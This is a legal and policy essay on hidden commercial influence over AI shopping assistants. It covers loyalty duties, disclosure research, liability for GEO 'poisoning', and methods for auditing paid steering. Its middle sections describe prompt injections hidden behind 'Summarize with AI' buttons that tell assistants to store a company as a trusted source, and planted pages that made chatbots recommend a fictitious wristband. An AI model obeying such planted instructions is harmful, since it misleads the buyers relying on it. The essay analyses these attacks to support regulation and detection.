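Even sympathetic readers find the duty vague, and Tuch concedes that its advocates need to be more specific about what it requires. It is harder for a vendor to check whether it has served somebody's best interests than whether it has printed the word "sponsored". Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, answer that lawmakers should add specific rules to the general duty in five areas, one of which is influencing people. Benthall and Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), call this combination a "loyalty two-step". A specific rule could ban payment for recommendations, while the general duty would cover tricks that lawmakers had not foreseen.

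Differences in taste are a harder problem. Two people with the same flat and the same dog may want different vacuums because one dislikes noise and the other wants to spend less. Under Benthall and Shekman's method, designers assess users' interests and combine them into an objective for the system to pursue, but any such objective will suit some people better than others.

Supporters of a duty of loyalty disagree on how far it should go. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests that a fiduciary agent could take a broader view of a user's health and well-being, which might annoy someone who only wants to know where to buy good chocolate. Riedl and Desai, by contrast, argue that a developer may be disloyal if it imposes its own idea of harmlessness on a user who loses out as a result.

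These disagreements matter less for hidden commercial influence. Nobody can say for certain which vacuum is best for our buyer, but the buyer's preferences plainly don't include the vendor's commission. A court could therefore ask whether the vendor let its revenue affect the recommendation without deciding which recommendation was right.

### Free assistants and competition

A strict duty could also make assistants more expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act would push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees, because an agent could not use the data it handles for advertising or profiling. People who can't spend $20 a month might then lose a service they value, even though most of the answers they get from it have nothing to do with shopping.

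This is a serious objection to that part of the bill, but not to a duty of loyalty in general. Balkin's version would leave targeted ads in place, and a vendor can sell ad space below an answer without letting advertisers influence the answer. Steered advice can also cost users as much as a subscription, since a buyer who overpays by $40 for a vacuum has lost the price of two months' service.

Others would leave the matter to the market, since users can switch to an assistant with a better reputation. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes efforts to create market pressure for loyal agents, drawing on a voluntary fiduciary pledge by the GliaNet Alliance. Consumer Reports is also working with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab on the Loyal Agents project, which aims to develop tests of agents' care and loyalty. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design”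 In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal shopping agent as one that would resist hidden kickbacks, such as a manufacturer's payment for a recommendation.

Such tests could help a good deal, because competition only rewards loyalty that customers can recognise. Someone who is happy with an overpriced vacuum has no reason to leave the assistant that recommended it. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. People who use an agent may never see the options it rejected.

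### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

Disclosure may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and each got a suggestion from an adviser who had a better look at the jar. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was high, and the researchers disclosed this conflict to only some of the guessers.

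Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew the guesser would learn of the conflict suggested about $24. Guessers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they didn't discount it enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guesses in the three groups were roughly $14, $17 and $18, and they earned less with disclosure than without it.

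The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say, or may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to be biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations in further experiments and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

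Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiments, doctors and financial advisers have continuing relationships with the people they advise and reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, though it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the criticism is fair because real advisers with a conflict of interest often believe what they say.

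Only part of this result is likely to carry over to software. A language model presumably feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, and the assistants in the e-book experiment used almost the same sales tactics with a label as without one. But a vendor could produce the same exaggeration through training, because a model rewarded for selling would learn to push harder if a label reduced sales. The people who choose those rewards may also feel that the label clears them of blame. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility. The guessers' behaviour carries over more directly, because the e-book readers also changed their choices very little when they saw a label.

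### Keeping money out of the answer

A middle position would let vendors sell labelled ads beside an answer but ban paid influence on the answer itself. The vacuum's manufacturer could buy an ad below the recommendation but could not pay to be recommended, even if the vendor labelled the recommendation as paid.

To also cover the first case, the rule would have to treat ownership like payment. The assistant could still recommend its vendor's own vacuum, but the vendor could not use the system prompt or the ranking formula to favour that vacuum because it owns or profits from it. The rule would have to treat commissions on purchases made in the chat the same way, even if every shop pays the same rate. Some buyers want the convenience of buying in the chat, so the vendor could let them ask for it instead of building in a preference for it.

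Such a rule is easier to apply than a full duty of loyalty, because nobody has to define the user's interest or decide whether a relationship is close enough to be fiduciary. It would also preserve most of the advertising that vendors now sell openly. But it would allow a clearly labelled payday loan ad below an answer to someone in debt, which a duty of loyalty might forbid as exploitation. It would also do nothing about careless advice, or about pages that sellers write for assistants to find.

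OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers resembles this rule in the second case, and Anthropic goes further by advertising Claude as ad-free. Neither promise clearly bars a vendor from favouring its own products.

Breaking either promise would probably be deceptive under US law, since both are express claims that matter to users. Genasci Smith and colleagues list several companies that the FTC pursued in 2024 over false claims about AI, including DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. Those cases concerned the products' abilities, but the FTC's case against LendEDU applied the same law to a promise of unbiased rankings.

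A promise protects users only while the vendor keeps making it. OpenAI has relaxed its rules on ads near sensitive topics, and it could also withdraw its promise of independent answers. If it clearly told users before it began selling recommendations, the old promise would no longer support a deception claim over the new answers. A law against paid influence would prohibit those sales even with notice, and it would also bind vendors that have never promised independent answers.

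## Who is liable when an outsider plants the recommendation?

A ban on paid influence would not help a buyer when an outsider manipulates the assistant. Suppose an AI vendor sells no vacuums and takes no money from anyone who does. A manufacturer can still get its vacuum recommended by filling the web with material that assistants are likely to quote, or by hiding an instruction where an assistant will read it. The manufacturer is the obvious one to hold liable, but it may be small, abroad or hard to identify. Regulators may therefore ask whether the vendor should have prevented the manipulation, even though the vendor is in some sense a victim too.

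### How planted content reaches an answer

When an assistant searches the web, its search system ranks passages by how well they match the question and gives only the top few to the language model. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a seller's text must therefore resemble users' questions closely enough to be selected, and must then persuade the model to favour the product. Companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) work on both. They write many versions of the text to match different questions and spread them across sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit.

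Because of the cut-off, a small change in ranking can change an answer. If an assistant reads ten passages, a page that rises from eleventh place to tenth replaces another, although neither product has changed. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models, each in two wordings that differed in about 13% of the words. The set of cited websites changed for every question on the three Gemini models, for 83% on GPT-5.4 and for 13% on GPT-4o. They don't report how much the citations change when someone repeats a question word for word, so the new wording may not explain all of the difference.

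An assistant may treat a prompt injection as an instruction, so the injected text doesn't have to look like good evidence. If the instruction is to remember something, it can affect answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page it came from.

### Documented campaigns

The best-documented injection attempts came from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button sent the assistant a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some links tried to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Free tools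 make such buttons easy to add.

Microsoft counted attempts to plant recommendations, but not how many of them changed what an assistant recommended. It found that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Thomas Germain of the BBC showed that a planted web page can change AI answers by publishing an article on his own website claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. According to Gizmodo, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Claude did not pick it up as quickly. Google's answer had changed by the time Gizmodo checked. The test was easy because hardly anyone else had written about tech journalists who eat hot dogs, whereas a vacuum manufacturer competes with thousands of pages. But in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist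 who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain also mentions a study of a commercial version, which found that in about 44% of cases where users asked for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

The most elaborate test comes from China, where abusive GEO is called "poisoning". Caixin Global (2026) describes it as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture a consensus. For a consumer-rights programme broadcast on 15 March 2026, state television reporters invented a wristband called Apollo-9 with "quantum-entanglement sensors". *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the reporters uploaded more than a dozen articles to a GEO platform called Liqing, and two mainstream AI models recommended the wristband within hours. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it, according to the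 China Media Project (2026).

ByteDance responded that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's core reasoning. Alibaba's statement may be true, but it doesn't address the problem, since a model can reason well from false reviews.

One GEO operator told the reporters that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get them into the top three on any platform. The broadcast's text, published by 环球网 as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*, does not independently verify these claims. Another operator, filmed with a hidden camera, admitted, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]," as quoted in TechRepublic's *China Probe*.

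The trade continued after the broadcast. In June, Beijing Youth Daily reported in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026) that firms were now advertising "source management" and similar services. Many of the customers were small or new brands that could not afford large advertising campaigns. Sellers of health products and cosmetics were also keen, which is worrying because false claims about those products can do more harm than false claims about a vacuum cleaner.

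### Where ordinary optimisation ends

Helping assistants find accurate information is legitimate marketing that can benefit buyers. If the maker of the mid-priced vacuum publishes clear figures for noise and battery life, an assistant is more likely to identify the vacuum as suitable for a small flat. Wen and colleagues think that honest and malicious optimisers both want visibility, but that only the honest ones keep their claims true and verifiable.

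Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who study competition law at Nankai University, take a similar view in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026). They argue that publishing something repeatedly isn't unlawful in itself, and that a regulator should ask whether the content is true, whether the seller spread it by fair means, whether people can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads them.

American and European law draw the line in roughly the same place.

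| What the manufacturer does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Publishes accurate specifications that assistants can read easily | Lawful |
| Ranks its own vacuum first on a page that clearly shows who owns it | Usually lawful if the factual claims are true |
| Presents the same ranking as the work of an independent reviewer | Misleading, and may break the US reviews rule |
| Pays people to praise the vacuum in forums without saying so | Misleading, because it hides a material connection |
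| Invents owners' reviews | Banned specifically in both the US and the EU |
| Hides an instruction to assistants in a page or link | Probably deceptive or unfair, and possibly a computer offence |

A manufacturer may be liable for misleading consumers even if only a machine read its page. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1922, in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. The company sold shops underwear labelled as wool that was partly cotton. The shops knew what they were buying, but the Court held the manufacturer responsible because its labels gave shops the means to mislead their customers. A manufacturer that plants a false test score for assistants to repeat is doing much the same thing. A hidden instruction to recommend a product makes no claim about it, but the FTC can also act against deceptive practices, and this one leads buyers to mistake the manufacturer's choice for the assistant's.

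True but one-sided content is harder to judge. Chen and Zhu imagine a company that publishes many articles repeating its strengths, none plainly false, until assistants draw a lopsided conclusion. They consider it unsettled how existing law would treat the campaign as a whole. The test in American law is the overall impression an advertisement leaves, but a court would have to decide whether 40 separate web pages are one advertisement.

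The firm that runs the campaign can be liable as well as its client. In 2010 the FTC settled with Reverb Communications, a public relations agency whose staff posted reviews of clients' games on iTunes while posing as ordinary customers. A GEO agency that did this on Reddit would be in the same position, even if it was really trying to influence an AI assistant.

Software makers are less directly involved than the people who use their tools to plant recommendations. A court in Hangzhou still ordered two companies whose AI writing tools produced fake promotional posts to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). In a comparable case, the FTC obtained an order in 2024 against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. A plugin designed only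 to slip instructions into an assistant's memory would be harder to defend than Rytr's tool, which had other uses.

China has also fined GEO firms themselves. In June 2026 a Beijing regulator fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. According to *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026), the company, which had served 27 clients, had claimed a 49% market share and an overall score of 99.6 and spread these figures through media outlets to improve its own ranking in AI answers. A Shenzhen firm received the same fine for inventing industry ratings and posting them on social platforms, the technology site IT Home reported in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (IT之家, 2026).

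Chen and Zhu explain that under Chinese law, a regulator can punish invented rankings without proving that an AI quoted them or that they fooled a consumer. The regulator needs more evidence to show that the firm disrupted the AI service itself. The FTC doesn't have to find a deceived buyer either, so it could build a case on the fake page alone. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China now also has voluntary GEO standards covering contracts, pricing and manipulation.

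### Is a hidden instruction a computer crime?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending it information or a command. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. A false entry in an assistant's memory arguably does that, because the assistant will treat it as the user's own preference.

A user who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button agrees to a summary, not to a lasting change in the assistant's memory, though the company behind the button would argue that the user chose to click and that the assistant accepts ready-made prompts by design. Text on the company's own website is a harder case for prosecutors, since the company put it there and the assistant retrieved it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read another part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, which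 suggests that it may be reluctant to read this part broadly. Private lawsuits under the Act usually require losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A vendor might spend that much on an investigation, but a vacuum buyer would lose far less.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits better, because it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the reliability of data. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise altering data intentionally and without right, at least in cases that are not minor, but many marketing buttons might count as minor. Consumer law will usually be easier to use, because an authority doesn't have to prove intent.

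### Can the vendor be liable for weak defences?

Endorsement rules don't fit a vendor whose AI was manipulated by an outsider, because the vendor has no material connection to disclose. The FTC would instead have to argue that the vendor's failure to guard against manipulation was unfair.

The closest precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham*, a data-security case. Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 people. The FTC alleged that the thefts led to at least $10.6 million in fraud, and that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and used easily guessed passwords. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, holding that a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen even if someone else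 caused it more directly. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham's security was inadequate. The company settled later that year without paying a fine.

An AI vendor would have a better excuse than Wyndham, which had allegedly neglected ordinary precautions such as firewalls. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, so the FTC would have to identify reasonable measures that the vendor had failed to take. Microsoft says its own measures include filtering known attacks, separating users' instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete stored memories. Microsoft's report made the risk public in February 2026, so a vendor that still let any link write to an assistant's memory without asking the user would be in a weak position.

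The FTC would also need to show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid. Users could check their assistant's memory, but few would think to. Even if the FTC won, it could not simply order the vendor to have "reasonable" defences. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out a data-security order because the order didn't specify clearly enough what the company had to do.

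A case over ordinary GEO would be weaker still, because an assistant has to rely on somebody's pages and a vendor can't check every claim on the web. Google's spam policies now expressly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses, though Google describes this as clarifying what it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such manipulation is hard to stop at its source.

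### Does "unbiased" become false?

A planted review would not break OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, because the manufacturer that planted it hasn't bought an ad. A vendor that advertises "unbiased answers" has made a broader claim. A planted review doesn't make that claim false if users take it to mean only that the vendor accepts no money and takes no side. But if users take it to mean that sellers can't influence the answers, it may have been false from the start, whether or not the vendor knew.

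Knowledge still makes the vendor's position worse. If its own tests show that sellers have manipulated most of its answers about vacuums, and it keeps presenting its picks as reliable, it is leaving out something buyers would want to know. It would also struggle to blame technical limits, which the FTC's July 2026 proposal excuses. And it could owe more money. To get refunds for a deceptive practice under Section 19 of the FTC Act, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent, and an ignored internal warning would help prove that.

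### What diligence requires in Europe

No court appears to have applied the EU's standard of professional diligence to an assistant's choice of sources, but some specific rules suggest how one might. The EU's blacklist forbids traders to say that reviews come from people who bought or used a product unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. An assistant that tells our buyer "owners love how it handles dog hair" comes close to making that claim.

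British law goes further by requiring traders that publish consumer reviews, or information derived from them, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fake ones. A summary of owners' opinions looks like information derived from reviews, so a vendor could be liable for having no system to detect fakes, even if nobody paid it.

Blaming the model probably won't help a vendor, given the Hamm ruling on chatbots. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) reports that another German court held Google liable for claims in an AI Overview. Manic expects such liability to make assistants stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That could hurt an honest small manufacturer with few reviews.

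Chen and Zhu propose that an AI provider should be neither liable for everything it quotes nor excused because its technology is neutral. They would base liability on how much control the provider had, whether it was at fault and what harm resulted, and they favour stricter checks on sources in medicine, law and finance. This seems a sensible reading of diligence too, since a vendor should check more before repeating that a fund is safe than before repeating that a vacuum is quiet.

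### Does Section 230 protect the vendor?

American law gives online services a defence that has no close European equivalent. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a service is generally not liable as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information the service helped create or develop. A manufacturer therefore can't use it to defend its own pages, but an AI vendor might use it when its assistant repeats them.

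Two FTC cases mark the limits. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's private telephone records, which it obtained through outside researchers. It argued that the researchers had provided the information. In 2009 an appeals court disagreed, because Accusearch had solicited the confidential records and paid for them. The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "specifically encourages" what makes the content unlawful.

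LeadClick managed a network of marketers who advertised weight-loss products on fake news sites with invented reporters and customer comments. It knew about the sites and sometimes asked for changes to them. In 2016 another appeals court held it liable and denied it Section 230 protection, so it had to repay $11.9 million. A GEO agency that commissions fake vacuum reviews looks a lot like LeadClick, but a vendor whose assistant finds those reviews does not, because it neither paid for them nor asked anyone to lie.

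If the assistant only quotes a page and links to it, the vendor has a good defence. Courts have protected even clumsy excerpts. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search result placed his name beside a reference to a child indecency case. He had nothing to do with that case, which appeared next to his own in a list of Texas court decisions. Google won because it had only shortened someone else's text.

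An assistant usually does more than shorten its sources. When it writes "For your flat and your dog, I'd pick this one", the model has selected the facts, combined them and added a verdict that no web page contains, so the vendor is arguably responsible for at least part of the content. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI output of this kind might not be protected.

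The vendor could still argue that it added nothing unlawful, because if the assistant accurately paraphrases a false battery figure, the lie came from the manufacturer. That argument is reasonable for the figure but weaker for the recommendation, which came from the model. No federal appeals court seems to have ruled on the question. In any case, Section 230 would be a poor defence against a claim over a false promise of unbiased answers, because the vendor wrote that promise itself.

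### Should assistants label optimised sources?

Wen and colleagues want vendors to reveal more about the sources behind an answer. Users could open a panel explaining why they got that answer, or switch to one based on different sources. The assistant would also show a label when a source it relied on had commercial ties, as indicated by, for example, an affiliate link or a "sponsored" tag in the page's code. Vendors would rank sources that hid such ties lower or exclude them.

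They accept that labels can backfire if too many answers carry them, and that labeling an accurate page may make people distrust the page without good reason. They would therefore rather miss some commercial sources than wrongly label others, and would test the wording on users first.

The clearest signs of a commercial tie are ones that honest sellers add themselves, so a manufacturer that tags its sponsored review would get a label, while one that secretly paid for the same review would not. Wen and colleagues worry that hidden promotion already beats open advertising, and their labels could make that worse unless vendors also caught and penalised secret payments.

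They also want vendors to require "explicit attribution when optimization is present". Taken literally, this goes too far, because almost every business writes its website to be found, and even a retailer that puts its prices in a table has optimised its page for assistants. If all such pages were labelled, our buyer would learn only that companies want to sell things. Their narrower proposal, to label only clear commercial ties, avoids that problem and lets the honest manufacturer make its figures easy to find.

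## How can hidden influence be proved?

Suppose a consumer authority suspects that a manufacturer has secretly paid for an AI assistant to recommend its products. An official asks the assistant which robot vacuum suits a small flat with a dog, and it recommends that manufacturer's model. A secret payment would explain the answer, but so would a good product, a famous brand or chance. To prove its case, the authority needs many answers collected under controlled conditions, the vendor's records or, usually, both.

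### Why one answer proves little

AI shopping recommendations change from one run to the next. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same shopping question twice, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

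Answers also depend on who is asking. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put short descriptions of imaginary buyers before their questions, and the AI assistants used somewhat different sources for each buyer. A vendor could choose to steer only users who seem well off, and testing with an account that has no history would not reveal this.

An instruction in a system prompt is at least written down. If the vendor instead rewards the model during fine-tuning for mentioning a brand, the preference is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and nobody can find it by reading them.

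A brand may also come up often for innocent reasons. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three assistants to Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Turning web search off barely changed the pattern, so the models had probably learned it in training. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that, averaged over many topics, GPT recommended its most-recommended brand or other entity in 75.9% of 207 responses, Gemini in 71.2% and DeepSeek in 70.3%. These patterns can arise without payment, because people write more about famous brands, and some brands are famous because they are good.

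Monaco and colleagues tested the effect of a brand's name separately from its merits by giving four models five product pages to rank and changing only the names on one page. Replacing that page's real brand and product names with invented ones lowered its average position from 3.21 to 3.65. When the researchers tried other real brands, the better-known ones did not rank significantly higher than the lesser-known ones. Rewriting the page in styles used in generative engine optimisation, without altering the facts, moved it by only 0.02 places. The models were given all five pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting helps a page get found.

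An auditor could use the same swap to check whether a vendor's own products are favoured, by putting the vendor's brand on a page and then replacing it with a rival's. Monaco and colleagues did not test this.

### *ACCC v Trivago*

A court has already examined a ranking influenced by commission, although on a hotel website rather than an AI assistant. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the consumer regulator (ACCC) sued Trivago, which compares the prices different booking sites charge for the same hotel, in the Federal Court of Australia. Trivago displayed one offer for each hotel in large green type. Booking sites bid against each other on the fee they paid Trivago for each click on their offer. According to the ACCC, Trivago presented the green offer as the cheapest or otherwise the best, but chose it mainly for the fee.

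A computer scientist for each side studied the algorithm and Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that the algorithm had selected a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. But that figure includes cheaper offers that Trivago never displayed because the fee was too low, and the green offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings. Still, when the green offer wasn't the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest one 95.9% of the time.

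The experts disagreed about how much the fee affected which offer won. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a model to predict the winning offers and found that the fee had a relative importance of 52.9% to 59.2%, while price hardly mattered. Trivago's expert, Parkes, changed the inputs to the algorithm and checked whether the winner changed. By that method, price was the most important factor, and the fee had an importance of 33.8% to 44.8%. Parkes compared the problem to a neighbourhood where all flats cost about the same. Renters there would seem to care more about natural light than rent, but only because they don't visit overpriced flats.

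The fee was "a very significant factor" under either method, so the judge did not choose between them. The ACCC's chair goes further in the regulator's summary, *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, saying that the rankings were "based primarily on" what booking sites would pay.

Trivago also argued that a high fee was a sign of a good offer, since a booking site will pay more for a click that is likely to lead to a booking. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert could see how the sites decided what to bid. Trivago called no employees as witnesses, and the judge refused to assume that one input, a "landing page score", measured quality just because company documents described it that way. An AI vendor that defends its commissions as a sign of good service would need better evidence.

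The ACCC did not have to prove that anyone had been deceived. Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. In its penalty judgment, the Federal Court of Australia estimated that consumers had overpaid by about A$30 million, allowing for cancellations. Clicks on more expensive offers shown in green had earned Trivago at least A$53 million more than clicks on the cheapest offers would have. The judge found that Trivago had intentionally designed the algorithm, but reached no conclusion about senior managers' involvement.

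Experts could examine an assistant's product ranking in much the same way if it also gives each product a score. The language model that writes the answer has no comparable list of inputs, so experts would have to test it by changing one thing at a time and counting what happens, as Parkes did.

### How to run an outside audit

Outsiders can run such a test without the vendor's help. Suppose an auditor suspects that a vacuum brand pays for recommendations in an assistant's free version but not in its subscription version.

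1. **Matched prompts.** The auditor puts the same realistic questions to both versions, from the same country and with the same account history.
2. **Repeated runs.** The auditor asks each question several times, in random order and over the same days, so that a software update affects both versions alike. The questions must go through the consumer app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's app and its developer interface moments apart, and on average the two shared only 12% of the web domains they displayed.
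3. **A comparison condition.** Here the subscription version provides it. An auditor could also compare answers before and after a deal begins, or in countries with and without it, and check whether rival brands changed too.
4. **Blind coding.** The people who record which vacuum each answer recommends don't know which version wrote it. Software can do much of this work if people check it. Monaco and colleagues had a model list the brands in each answer, and a manual check of 30 answers found 96% of the names correct.
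5. **Correction for many brands.** If an auditor tested 1,176 brands separately at the usual 5% level, about 59 would appear to be favoured or disfavoured by chance alone. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Monaco and colleagues apply to their own tests, limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. An auditor who names a single suspect brand in advance doesn't need it.

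Researchers have already used invented accounts to study ChatGPT's labelled ads, but influence without a label requires many more answers. Suppose the brand appears in 20% of the subscription version's answers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 30% in the free version. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of answers needed in each condition is

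n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The two products in the middle measure how much the answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small effect takes many answers. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 in each condition, so a vendor could tilt its recommendations slightly for millions of people with little risk that an outsider would notice.

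The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 29 questions ten times each produces 290 answers, but these are better evidence about those 29 questions than about shopping questions in general. Monaco and colleagues therefore treat the question, not the answer, as the sampled unit.

If the audit finds the brand in 30% of free answers and 20% of subscription answers, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But subscribers may be using a different model, or the free version may have a new product feed or search more of the manufacturer's pages. Any of these could produce the same result as a payment, and the audit is no evidence of what anyone at the company intended. Finding no difference wouldn't clear the vendor either, since the vendor might steer both versions. A good audit is most useful for deciding where to investigate and for convincing a court that a demand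 for records is reasonable.

### Can software spot the advertisement?

Another approach is to look for signs of advertising in the text itself. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several detectors on answers from AI search services, after language models had inserted an ad into some of the answers. They then had models write new ads for the same products in styles that varied by whether the ad was openly promotional or hid its purpose, and whether it appealed to emotion or gave practical reasons.

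| Detector | Ads found in the original style | Covert, rational ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, which labels each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MPNet, which checks pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, which only checks which words occur | 91.4% | 43.0% |

ModernBERT's lowest score in any style was 98.8%. The random forest is light enough to run on a phone, where people would want an ad blocker, but it missed more than half of the covert ads. A vendor that knew which detector people used could change its style to evade it.

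Even the best detector would be less reliable outside the laboratory. It wrongly flagged roughly 10 of 4,316 answers without ads, which is an excellent result when nearly a third of the test answers contain ads. But if only one in 1,000 real answers contained an ad, the same error rate would produce about two false alarms for every ad the detector found.

Heineking and colleagues also inserted their ads into answers that were already finished. If a vendor steers the whole answer, there may be no separate addition to find. A needless warning about the mid-priced vacuum's battery, for example, doesn't look like an ad. A detector can also only recognise promotional language, which an assistant may have copied from an enthusiastic but unpaid reviewer.

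### Records inside the company

The vendor's records can answer questions that no outside test can.

| Record | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| Contracts, invoices and commission rates | That a seller paid, and for what |
| System prompts and the dates of changes | That the vendor told the assistant to favour a product |
| Fine-tuning examples and reward rules | That training favoured a brand or higher revenue |
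| Ranking weights and internal tests | That commission or ownership changed the order |
| Logs of retrieved pages and stored memories | That a seller's page or a planted instruction reached the assistant |
| Staff messages | What people at the company knew and wanted |

These records can still be incomplete or misleading. A contract may call the payment "marketing support", and a model trained to increase sales could come to favour high-commission brands without any document naming them. But investigators with access to the system can run a comparison that outsiders cannot, by asking the same questions with and without the suspicious instruction, or before and after the model was fine-tuned. Vendors replace their models often, so an authority should act early to order them to preserve the relevant version.

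The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, answer questions or testify. It can send one to the vacuum manufacturer as well as the vendor. If the recipient refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The registry of commercial arrangements proposed in Congress would help companies answer these demands and the FTC's orders for reports under Section 6(b).

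Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can demand information from very large services such as ChatGPT and inspect their premises. It can also require them to give access to their databases and algorithms and explain how these work. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for giving misleading information. These powers are for enforcing the Act, which also gives vetted researchers some access to data. To investigate breaches of consumer law that cross borders, national authorities can demand documents, trace payments and make test purchases under a false identity.

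Financial supervisors have the most routine access, but mainly to firms they license. The SEC can examine a registered investment adviser's records without suspecting wrongdoing. It can also subpoena an unlicensed AI vendor, but normally only after opening a formal investigation. Britain's FCA can require information from licensed firms, order an expert report at a firm's expense, and appoint investigators if it suspects that a company is doing regulated business without permission.

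### When must an authority prove payment or intent?

How much of this evidence an authority needs depends on the rule it is enforcing.

| Claim | Payment? | Intent? |
|---|---|---|
| US deception: a false promise that ads don't affect answers | Yes, in practice, because the promise is about ads | No |
| US deception: an undisclosed material connection | Payment or another tie | No |
| US unfairness | No | No |
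| EU blacklist: hidden paid rankings or editorial content | Yes | No |
| EU Article 7(2): hidden commercial intent | No | The practice must have a commercial purpose, but the trader need not intend to mislead |
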